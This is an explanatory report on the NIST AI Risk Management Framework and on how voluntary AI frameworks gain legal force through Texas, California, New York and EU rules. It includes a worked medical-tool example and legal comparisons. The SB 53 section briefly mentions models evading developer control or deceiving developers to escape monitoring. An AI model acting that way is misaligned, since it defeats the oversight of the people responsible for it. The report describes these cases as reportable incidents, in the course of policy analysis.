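The AI Risk Management Framework covers any harm from any AI system, whereas New York's law makes employers measure one kind of harm from one kind of tool. But the framework is not legally binding on its own. NIST, the agency that wrote it, is a measurement agency in the US Commerce Department and doesn't regulate AI companies. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to develop the framework, and NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023, after three public workshops and comments on two drafts.

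NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk much as the EU AI Act does but, unlike the Act's Article 9, it also covers harm to organisations, society and the environment. NIST wrote the framework for everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, so it has no separate lists for developers and deployers.

The framework is a guideline, not a technical standard. In a presentation on AI standards, NIST (2026) distinguished the voluntary guidelines it writes itself from standards, which need consensus and the approval of a recognised body.

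### What NIST means by trustworthy AI

The framework starts from seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- **Valid and reliable.** The system does its intended job accurately and consistently. NIST treats this as the base for the other six.
- **Safe.** It doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- **Secure and resilient.** It withstands attacks and recovers from unexpected events.
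- **Accountable and transparent.** People can get information about the system, its output, and who made which decisions about it.
- **Explainable and interpretable.** People can find out how the system reached a result and what the result means for them.
- **Privacy-enhanced.** It protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over information about themselves.
- **Fair, with harmful bias managed.** It addresses discrimination and unequal access. NIST warns that reducing bias doesn't guarantee fairness, because a system with balanced predictions may still be inaccessible to disabled people.

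These characteristics are principles, and they overlap heavily with the European Expert Group's seven requirements. The Expert Group also listed human oversight and environmental well-being, which NIST doesn't count as characteristics but covers in the framework's detailed outcomes.

NIST accepts that the characteristics on its list can conflict, for example when protecting privacy makes a model less accurate. Analysis can measure such a trade-off, but the choice depends on the values at stake. NIST asks only that organisations make that choice openly and be able to justify it. It also leaves the choice of metrics, and "the precise threshold values for those metrics", to human judgement.

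### Four functions and 72 outcomes

The main part of the framework, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), turns the characteristics into work for an organisation. It divides this work into four functions, which are subdivided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

| Function | Purpose | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policies, assign responsibility and build a culture that takes risk seriously | 6 | 19 |
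| Map | Understand what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Test the system and track its risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decide what to do about the risks, then respond to incidents | 4 | 13 |

Each subcategory describes an outcome. One category under Measure, for instance, is that organisations evaluate their systems for the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Its 13 subcategories include ones on safety (Measure 2.6), privacy (2.10), fairness and bias (2.11) and environmental impact (2.12).

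NIST expects most organisations to set up the Govern function first, then map, measure and manage the risks of each system, and repeat the process as the system changes. But it says the actions are not a checklist and need not follow a set order. An organisation may apply all 72 subcategories or choose the ones that suit its needs and resources. A company's claim to "follow the NIST framework" therefore means little until the company lists the subcategories it has applied and what it did for each.

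Map 1.5 of the framework reads, in full, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. Map 1.5 is more specific than a principle because it calls for organisations to set a tolerance and record it, but it doesn't specify who sets the tolerance, how high it may be or what happens if nobody sets one.

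### The Playbook and the profiles

Organisations that want more detail can use the Playbook, an online companion that suggests actions for achieving each outcome. It is also voluntary, and users can choose which suggestions to follow.

A profile adapts the framework to a sector or a technology. In a slide presentation, NIST contrasted profiles with a single organisation's "use case". For example, guidance for the lending sector would be a profile, while a bank's application of the framework to the facial recognition it uses for new customers would be a use case.

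NIST published its profile for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, in July 2024. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), the profile covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and links more than 200 suggested actions to the four functions. One risk is confabulation, when a model confidently states something false. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) points out that organisations are still supposed to apply the profile according to their own requirements, risk tolerance and resources.

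Organizations outside NIST have written more demanding versions of the framework. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) gives developers of general-purpose models guidance on individual subcategories and marks some as high priority, including setting risk tolerances and estimating the likelihood and size of each impact. For banks and other financial companies, the Cyber Risk Institute has expanded the framework into 230 control objectives, with examples of controls and of evidence that a company has them. But the institute's version applies to a whole enterprise and doesn't prescribe what an individual use requires, as *AI-GRACE* (2026) notes, so a bank could work through all 230 objectives and still have to decide how accurate its loan software should be.

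The newest NIST project is a profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water. Sheh and Stanley (2026) set out the plan in April in *Concept Note*. The profile would help operators choose risk management practices and then tell their suppliers, in usable terms, what they need from an AI system. It could cover AI agents that respond to cyberattacks and software that predicts whether a network will stay stable. Sheh and Stanley want it to address the sector's strict needs, such as predictable behaviour and equipment that fails safely. Operators can't apply the profile yet, because the note only describes what it will cover and asks for input.

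### One risk, from policy to release

Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool that summarises patients' notes. The summary might leave out a penicillin allergy, and a doctor who relied on it could prescribe the drug, which might kill the patient. The table follows this risk through the framework. The company, the tool and all the figures are invented.

| Subcategory | What the company does | Record it keeps |
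|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.3 | Decides that any tool that could affect treatment gets its fullest testing | Dated policy |
| Govern 2.3 | Makes its chief medical officer responsible for the release decision | Signed appointment that includes the power to stop a release |
| Map 3.2 | Works out what an omission could cost, in injuries as well as money | Cost assessment |
| Map 5.1 | Estimates how often omissions will occur and how serious they could be, using past incidents and doctors' comments | Entry in the risk register |
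| Map 1.5 | Decides to tolerate omissions in no more than 0.5% of notes that mention an allergy | Dated statement of the limit and the reasons for it |
| Measure 1.1 | Chooses the omission rate as its metric and notes what it can't measure, such as how many doctors will stop reading the full notes | Definition of the metric and list of gaps |
| Measure 2.1 and 2.3 | Tests the tool on 2,000 notes like those its customers write | Description of the notes, version of the tool, results |
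| Manage 1.3 | Plans and makes a fix | Record of the change and the reason for it |
| Measure 2.6 | Tests again, compares the residual risk with the tolerance, and checks that the tool fails safely | Second test report, with the margin of uncertainty |
| Manage 1.1 | Decides whether to release the tool | Signed decision with reasons |
| Manage 1.4 | Documents the remaining risk for hospitals and doctors | Statement of residual risk in the instructions |
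| Manage 2.4 | Gives named staff a way to switch the tool off | Procedure, and proof that someone has tried it |
| Manage 4.1 and 4.3 | Collects reports after release and tells hospitals about errors | Incident log and copies of the notices |

In the first test, the tool omits the allergy from 14 of the 2,000 summaries, or 0.7%. This is over the limit, so the company investigates and finds that the tool tends to miss allergies that appear once, near the end of a long note. Engineers add a second step that searches every note for allergies and inserts any that the summary lacks. The company then tests the new version on 2,000 new notes, because the engineers used the old ones to correct the tool and testing on them again would overstate its accuracy. This time it finds five omissions, or 0.25%.

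Measure 2.6 calls for a demonstration that the system's residual risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". The company seems at first to have shown this, since 0.25% is half the tolerance of 0.5%.

However, a test on 2,000 notes only estimates how the tool will perform on all the notes it will summarise. The 95% confidence interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty, runs from about 0.08% to 0.58%. If the true rate were 0.58%, a test of this size would still produce five or fewer omissions about one time in 40, so the company can't rule out that its tool exceeds the limit.

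NIST does recommend that tests come with "measures of uncertainty", so the company should report the interval. But the framework doesn't specify which figure to compare with the tolerance, and the answer decides whether the tool goes on sale:

| Rule for release | First test (14 omissions) | After the fix (5 omissions) |
|---|---|---|
| The observed rate is within 0.5% | 0.70%: don't release | 0.25%: release |
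| The top of the interval is within 0.5% | 1.17%: don't release | 0.58%: don't release |
| The test hasn't shown that the rate is over 0.5% (the bottom of the interval is within 0.5%) | 0.38%: release | 0.08%: release |

The last rule would have let the company sell the original tool without fixing it. Under that rule, whoever thinks the tool is dangerous has to prove it, and the company has a reason to run small tests, because checking fewer notes widens the interval and makes the danger harder to prove. Using the observed rate is simpler, but it doesn't account for the size of the test, so a company that tried ten notes and found no omissions would pass.

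For a risk this serious, the top of the interval is the safest figure to use, because patients would otherwise bear the consequences of the company's uncertainty. Using it needn't keep a good tool off the market for long. If the company tested another 2,000 notes and again found five omissions, it would have found ten in 4,000. The observed rate would still be 0.25%, but the top of the interval would fall to about 0.46%, and the tool would pass. With only 2,000 notes, the tool would have needed three omissions or fewer to pass.

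The company also has to decide which notes to count. Its 0.5% refers to notes that mention an allergy. If it had instead tested 2,000 ordinary notes, and only 500 mentioned an allergy, five omissions would be 0.25% of all the notes but 1% of the notes where the tool could make this mistake. Reporting only the lower percentage would be accurate, but it would mislead readers about how often the tool omits an allergy.

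Testing cannot show that 0.5% was the right limit. If hospitals use the tool on 200,000 such notes a year, the limit allows 1,000 missing allergies. NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". It says organisations should follow existing rules for their field where there are any, and otherwise "define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves. The draft European risk standard also lets the developer set the level. NIST defines tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk, which is a problem here because patients bear most of the risk.

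A similar gap appears when the company reports the remaining risk. Manage 1.4 covers risks to those who acquire the system and to its end users, in this case hospitals and doctors. Read literally, it leaves out patients, who neither buy nor use the tool. A careful company would include them anyway, because NIST elsewhere recognises that residual risk affects other people and communities.

Manage 2.1, one of the most useful subcategories, could make much of this argument unnecessary because it includes considering "viable non-AI alternative systems". Many hospitals already keep a separate list of each patient's allergies, and ordinary software could print that list above every summary the AI tool writes. If the list was complete, the doctor could still see any allergy the tool omitted.

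### How organisations use the framework

Reliable evidence about the framework's use is scarce. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* describes it as widely adopted, but adoption could mean anything from working through all 72 subcategories to mentioning NIST in a policy. Companies that sell compliance software or advice often publish adoption figures, but they benefit from making the framework look unavoidable. NIST collects examples from organisations that use the framework. These can show how a willing organisation applied it, but not what is typical, because organisations whose attempts failed are unlikely to volunteer.

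Research by Kolo (2025) on mid-sized companies suggests that knowing about the framework often doesn't lead to adopting it. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) tried to find out why by simulating a lender rather than observing real companies. They had a language model, GPT-5.5, play four roles: a top executive, the executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager, and the "system owner" who looks after the software day to day.

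Each simulated employee received the framework and a problem to solve with it. The problem concerned either a conventional model that scores loan applicants or an AI assistant that helps staff assess applications. There were three problems:

- a borderline refusal with a weak justification
- an unexplained gap in lending to a legally protected group
- staff who had drifted into relying on the software too much

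Simons and Broniatowski ran each combination five times, producing 120 answers. In a separate step, a language model scored the answers on two criteria. The first was "governance value", meaning that the work would help the organisation notice problems, make decisions or correct mistakes. Paperwork alone earned no credit. The second was whether the work would plausibly make harm less likely or less severe.

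| Simulated role | Answers with clear governance value |
|---|---|
| Top executive | 30 of 30 |
| Business-line executive | 18 of 30 |
| Middle manager | 6 of 30 |
| System owner | 3 of 30 |

All 120 answers showed that the simulated employee understood the problem and could turn the framework into suitable tasks. But the simulated system owners and middle managers, though they designed sensible checks, usually couldn't connect them to anyone with the power to pause the software or pay for a correction. In a real company, people in these roles are often the first to notice a problem.

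Only 22 of the 120 answers seemed likely to reduce risk. Of these, 17 concerned the scoring model and five concerned the assistant. A scoring model has thresholds and error rates that a company can monitor and adjust. Much of the assistant's risk came from how staff used it. None of the 20 answers about staff relying too heavily on the assistant earned full credit for reducing risk.

The patient-notes tool is more like the assistant. A test on 2,000 notes measures how often the tool omits an allergy, but not whether doctors will stop opening the full notes once they trust the summaries. That habit would make each omission more dangerous even if the omission rate stayed at 0.25%.

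The simulation is a useful stress test but weak evidence about real companies. Simons and Broniatowski acknowledge that their simulated employees knew unusually well who could decide what, that they studied only consumer lending, and that nobody has validated their scoring method. The result for executives also follows partly from the design, because an answer needed a link to someone in authority to score well, and the executives had that authority from the start. Simulated employees could understand the framework well and still be unable to act on what they found, and this finding is worth testing on real staff.

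### Does it reduce harm?

Nobody appears to have shown whether using the NIST AI Risk Management Framework reduces harm from AI. In 2023, NIST said it would later evaluate the framework's effectiveness, including whether it makes AI systems more trustworthy, but it doesn't seem to have published such an evaluation. No study seems to have compared the harm from companies that use the framework with that from similar companies that don't.

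Such a study would be hard to do well. More careful companies are probably both more likely to adopt the framework and less likely to cause harm anyway. Companies that look for incidents also find more of them, so a company that uses the framework well could appear more dangerous than one that keeps no log. A fairer test would track one measurable harm, such as omitted allergies, at several hospitals that adopted the framework at different times. The same outside reviewers would count the omissions before and after each hospital adopted it.

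The framework plausibly helps. The company in the example had set a limit and tested against it, so it found and fixed a fault that tripled its omission rate. A company with no process might have released the first version. But the benefit came from engineers who fixed the tool and an executive who was willing to wait, and a company could have both without NIST. The earlier experiment with machine learning engineers is another reason for caution, since most of them didn't follow the technical guide they received.

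NIST warns that using the framework won't by itself give an organisation the accountability, culture or incentives that effective risk management needs, and that these depend on commitment from senior leaders. It also recommends that when a system's risks are unacceptable, for instance because severe harm is already occurring, the organisation pause development or deployment until it can manage them. But a company that would lose its biggest customer by pausing has a strong incentive to judge the risk acceptable, and the framework doesn't change that incentive.

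### Signs of poor use

Using the framework produces so many documents that a company can look diligent without controlling any risk. Simons and Broniatowski observe that the easiest parts of adoption, such as meetings, dashboards and policies, are often the most visible. Slowing a release or redesigning people's work is harder and attracts less notice. An auditor, a customer or a new manager can look for several warning signs.

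One is a risk register that nobody acts on. A register is a list of risks, normally with an owner, a planned response and a deadline for each. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide to technology risks in general, recommends using registers to bring risks in individual systems to the attention of senior leaders, who can then provide oversight and resources. If "may omit allergies" has stayed on the register for a year with no decision or change in status, the register has only recorded the risk and, worse, could become evidence that the company knew about the danger.

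The dates on documents can also reveal that a company set its tolerance after the tests. If the notes company had seen its first result of 0.7% and then decided to tolerate 1%, its file would contain the same documents as an honest company's, and only the dates would show that the limit came after the result. Companies sometimes have good reasons to change a limit, such as new evidence about how often doctors make the same mistake. The file should then contain the old limit, the new one, the reason for the change, and the name of the person who approved it, who should not be the product's manager.

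It is also a bad sign if nobody can stop a release. Govern 2.3 makes executives responsible for decisions about risk, but a company can meet that wording with an executive who receives reports and never intervenes. It helps to ask when the company last delayed or cancelled a release because of a test result, and who made that decision. A company that has released dozens of AI products and can't name one delay may have been exceptionally careful, but more likely its tests don't influence its decisions.

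Some companies also define the system too narrowly. The file for the patient-notes tool might contain excellent tests of the software but nothing about the doctors who read the summaries. According to Simons and Broniatowski, more paperwork won't help a company that has misjudged where the risk comes from. Measure 1.1 partly addresses this by calling for a record of the risks that an organisation will not or cannot measure. Every real product has such risks, so a company that leaves the record blank has probably not thought about them.

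### The revision, and the values inside the framework

As of early December 2026, version 1.0 of the framework is still current. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page says the agency is revising it and lists no newer version. A March 2026 presentation (NIST, 2026) listed the revised framework as upcoming work. Any "version 2.0" found online is probably someone else's proposal or a mistake. The revision may not carry that number, because NIST changes the first digit only for a major revision, and a minor one would be version 1.1. Separately from any political instruction, NIST had promised a formal review by 2028.

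The current revision follows a political instruction. In January 2025, President Trump's administration rescinded the 2023 executive order that had promoted the framework, but the framework stayed in place. That July, the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". NIST now explains this in a notice above the original text on its *Executive Summary* (2023) page.

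The administration gave free speech as its main reason. It argued in the plan that government policy should not interfere with free expression, and that AI systems bought by the federal government should reflect the truth rather than "social engineering agendas". On this view, official guidance that treats misinformation as a risk could push companies to suppress lawful opinions that officials dislike. Similarly, whether companies should hire a diverse workforce is a contested political question, and it isn't obvious that the government should take a side in guidance on testing software.

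The instruction would affect the framework's list of outcomes unevenly. The list never mentions "misinformation" or "climate change", though Measure 2.12 covers environmental impact more generally. Diversity appears repeatedly. The entire Govern 3 category is about prioritizing workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and Map 1.2 calls for demographically diverse teams. Misinformation is a bigger subject in the generative AI profile, which the instruction doesn't mention. The instruction also doesn't mention fairness or bias, so NIST could follow it and keep Measure 2.11, which covers testing for both.

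NIST included diversity on the grounds that people with varied backgrounds voice more of their assumptions and so notice more problems. A team that speaks only English, for example, might not think of testing the patient-notes tool on a note that uses a drug's foreign brand name. If NIST deletes Govern 3, companies can still recruit a diverse team or ask outsiders to check the tests, but the framework will no longer prompt them to.

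The dispute shows that the framework was never purely technical. Statisticians can calculate the range of omission rates that fits a test, but they can't use statistics to decide which harms a company should look for. NIST made that choice in 2023 after public consultation, and the administration wants to change it. In its March presentation, NIST listed the revised framework among resources "to advance Administration priorities". Removing the references wouldn't make the framework neutral, because the remaining list would still favour some concerns over others. Supporters of the change can fairly reply that an elected government is entitled to set its own agency's priorities. But the next administration could use the same power to restore the references, which is a problem for companies that want their procedures to last for years.

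A second instruction, an executive order Trump signed on 29 September 2026, replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the federal government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the president calling it "a much more accurate term". Researchers normally reserve the word for a hypothetical intelligence beyond human abilities, so a framework for "super intelligence" that covered a tool for summarising notes would confuse many readers.

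NIST says it is updating its communications to use the new term. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has already renamed its planned AI guidance the *Cyber SI Profile*, but the main page for the risk framework still uses "AI". Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for a privacy professionals' association, says the order leaves legal definitions unchanged for now but complicates companies' governance programmes. The framework's title and contents could both change soon, so a company whose policies refer simply to "the NIST AI framework" would do better to name version 1.0 and keep a copy.

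## How voluntary frameworks become binding

NIST can't punish a company for ignoring its AI framework, but a legislature, a customer or a court can make ignoring it expensive. There are five common routes:

| Route | How the guidance gains force | What a company risks |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | A statute protects companies that follow it | Losing a defence |
| Purchasing condition | A government or large company buys only from suppliers that follow it | Losing the sale |
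| Contract term | The company promises a customer to follow it | Paying damages or losing the contract |
| Negligence | A court treats it as evidence of what a careful company does | Paying for the harm |
| Deception | The company tells the public that it follows it, and doesn't | An official order, sometimes a penalty |

California and New York require large developers of the most capable models to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. The EU uses a code of practice that companies can choose to sign.

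### The safe harbour in Texas

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a party from liability if it followed a stated practice. A Texas AI law that took effect on 1 January 2026 includes one that names NIST, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The law mostly prohibits intentional misconduct, such as building a system to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. Under the law, unequal results alone don't prove intent to discriminate.

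Section 552.105(e) of the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* makes compliance with a voluntary framework a condition of one defense against liability. A court may not find a defendant liable if the defendant discovers a violation through "an internal review process" and "substantially complies with the most recent version of" NIST's generative AI profile "or another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework for artificial intelligence systems".

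This defence covers only violations that the company itself discovers, so lawyers at Shook, Hardy & Bacon list it under "self-discovery". Following a framework matters only when the company discovers the violation through an internal review. Suppose a manager at a company that sells tenant-screening software secretly tuned it to reject Muslims. If an internal review uncovers this, the company has a defence only if it followed a framework. If a tester finds it, or a rejected tenant complains and the company then confirms it, the company has a defence without having followed one. The defence also doesn't expressly require the company to fix the software, whereas Colorado's repealed version did.

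Texas law also does not define "substantially complies". NIST's profile suggests more than 200 actions and lets organisations choose among them, so a company that carried out 60 could argue that it had substantially complied. A dated file like the one for the patient-notes tool would be its best evidence. Because the law refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, NIST can change the condition in Texas law by revising the profile.

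The safe harbour might not be worth much to a large company, so one that sincerely follows the NIST framework probably does so for other reasons. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Penalties are then $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that the company could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that it couldn't, plus up to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues. The law also presumes that the company used reasonable care unless the attorney general proves otherwise.

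### Buyers who insist

Purchasing conditions have already made some of NIST's other guidance binding in practice. The US Defense Department requires contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow NIST's guidelines for protecting it. A contractor that falsely claims to comply may have defrauded the government. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements in 15 contracts involving the Defense Department or NASA.

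Private buyers can also make voluntary frameworks binding through their contracts. Terms.Law (2026), a lawyer's website, observes that large customers reuse expectations first written for frontier developers, such as a published risk framework, independent verification and deadlines for reporting incidents. A small supplier might therefore have to meet terms modelled on a law that doesn't apply to it.

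If a hospital's contract says only that the supplier "shall follow the NIST AI Risk Management Framework", the supplier can pick a few of the framework's 72 subcategories and claim to have complied. The hospital would do better to set specific requirements: an allergy omission rate below 0.5% at the upper bound of the confidence interval, a test report before each new version goes live, and notice of any serious error within three days. It could then sue for breach without proving that the supplier was careless.

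Contract terms depend on bargaining power, though. A national hospital chain can demand these terms, but a village clinic will probably have to accept the supplier's standard ones. Patients take no part in the negotiation and usually can't enforce the contract.

### Evidence of reasonable care

A patient who suffers an allergic reaction because the notes tool left out an allergy could sue its developer for negligence. The patient would have to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the injury. The NIST framework doesn't define reasonable care, but either side could use it as evidence. The patient's expert might testify that careful developers set a tolerance and test against it. The company might produce its test reports, or the patient's lawyer might find a risk register showing that the company hadn't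 updated the entry "may omit allergies" for a year.

A company can be held liable even if it followed common practice in its industry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after missing the weather warnings because neither had a working radio. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a US appeals court still held these owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

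The same judge, Learned Hand, later expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of that harm. Suppose hospitals use the tool on 200,000 notes a year that mention an allergy, and one omission in 1,000 leads to an injury costing $1 million. The engineers' fix cut omissions from 0.7% to 0.25%, or from 1,400 a year to 500, which prevents 0.9 injuries a year that would have cost $900,000. If the fix costs $200,000 a year, selling the tool without it would be negligent.

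The remaining 500 omissions would still cause $500,000 of harm a year. If the company could prevent nearly all of that harm by spending $50,000 to print the hospital's own allergy list above each summary, failing to do so would also be negligent, even though the tool meets the company's tolerance of 0.5%. A company can therefore be found negligent even if it follows the NIST framework and stays within its own limit.

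Courts rarely do this arithmetic explicitly, and the figures are usually in dispute. Like outcome duties, negligence also imposes liability only after the harm, which is too late in a catastrophe.

### Promises that become deceptive

US law doesn't generally require companies to promise that their AI is safe, but it forbids them to deceive consumers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which had advertised that its tool detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The FTC alleged that the tool was 53% accurate when tested on general text.

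A company that advertises "we test every model for bias before release" takes a similar risk if it skips the tests. But "we take fairness seriously" is probably too vague to be false, and a promise about biological weapons probably doesn't affect which chatbot people buy. The FTC also normally can't fine a company for its first deceptive claim. It usually gets an order, and can seek penalties if the company violates the order.

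Dates and specific acts make a promise easier to check. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. Anyone will be able to ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor, which is more than the 2023 White House commitments allowed. It is harder to say how thorough the audit must be.

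The accord could also become law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making it binding. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act, with its licences for advanced models, would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

### California's SB 53

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), which covers the most capable models, solves some of the problems with deception law. It requires large developers to state how they manage catastrophic risks and penalises them for failing to do what they said, whether or not any consumer relied on the statement. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. The details below come from its enacted text.

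A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

The law covers only catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law does not cover biased hiring tools, regardless of how many people they reject.

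Large frontier developers have to publish three kinds of information:

- **A safety framework.** It must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from using models inside the company. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
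- **A transparency report for each new model.** This has to be out by the day of release. It summarises the company's risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part.
- **Honest statements.** The company may not make materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or about following its own framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

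It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that injures somebody. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would not normally have to report that its best model had just been stolen, even though a warning would be most useful then.

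The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. For a company just over the revenue threshold, each penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and publish a basic transparency report, but the law's penalty applies only to large developers, so the smaller companies' duties are barely obligations as this report uses the term.

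### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature first passed a stricter law in June 2025, which would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would change it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under the amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes duties closely modelled on California's instead of the ban.

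| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Threshold for a frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same |
| Threshold for a large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Framework | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten |
| Ordinary deadline for incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after confirming the incident or having good reason to believe it happened |
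| Deadline if lives are at risk | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |

New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the law, and pays for it by charging the large developers. Every two years, these developers must file a statement naming their main owners and a contact person. The office can write rules and add reporting requirements. That power could matter more than the differences in the table, because the office could ask for details that companies leave out of their frameworks. Private plaintiffs cannot seek penalties under either law.

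### The EU's duties and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act puts duties directly on developers of general-purpose models, and these duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Under Article 53, developers must document a model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Some of these duties don't apply to open-source models. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

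These duties are broadly worded, and a voluntary code explains how to meet them. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern Article 53. The chapter on safety and security concerns Article 55, so it is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

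As in California, a company that signs the safety chapter writes its own framework and decides which risks it will accept. But it must send the framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. The code also requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, within five days, even if nobody was hurt.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that had signed the whole code by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer complained of "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025).

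Signing the EU code of practice mainly changes how the European Commission treats a company. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that for signatories, enforcement will focus on whether they follow the code. Other companies must report what they do instead and show that it satisfies the AI Act, for instance by comparing their measures with the code's. They may also get more requests for information and for access to their models. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that fines may be smaller for signatories. The code therefore also affects Meta, which did not sign but may have to explain every gap between its own measures and the code's.

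Signing the code gives a developer less protection than following a harmonised standard, which creates a presumption of conformity and leaves the authority to prove a breach. A developer that follows the code can cite it as evidence of compliance, but the Commission can judge that evidence insufficient. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists yet, so the code is the best protection available. A company can withdraw its signature at any time, but its duties under the Act would continue.

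If a company's framework is weak, the EU's AI Office can argue that the company hasn't reduced systemic risk as Article 55 requires. California's attorney general can penalise a company for leaving out one of the ten subjects, lying or breaking its own rules, but not for setting weak rules.

### Should developers write their own rules?

Like open standards, self-written rules draw on developers' knowledge and suit a fast-changing technology, since a company can revise its framework in weeks. Brookings, a think tank, presents California's approach as a first step that makes companies disclose what they do, so that the evidence can be used to design later regulation. The law also modestly changes companies' incentives. A developer that quietly skips a promised test now risks a penalty as well as the embarrassment it risked before 2026, and an employee who reports it has legal protection.

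The difficulty is that a company can reduce this risk by promising less. Suppose three developers worry that a model might help someone make a biological weapon:

| Promise in the framework | What an authority would need to prove a breach |
|---|---|
| "We will take appropriate steps if a model shows dangerous capabilities." | That the company did practically nothing |
| "We will not release a model that gives novices significant help unless our safeguards are adequate." | Expert agreement on "significant" and "adequate" |
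| "We will not release a model that scores above 40% on our published test until outside experts have spent 200 hours failing to bypass its safeguards." | The test score, the experts' records and the release date |

All three might satisfy California's law, which requires companies to describe their thresholds but doesn't say how precise these must be. The third developer has made the most useful promise but is also the easiest to penalise, so its lawyers would have good reason to recommend the first wording.

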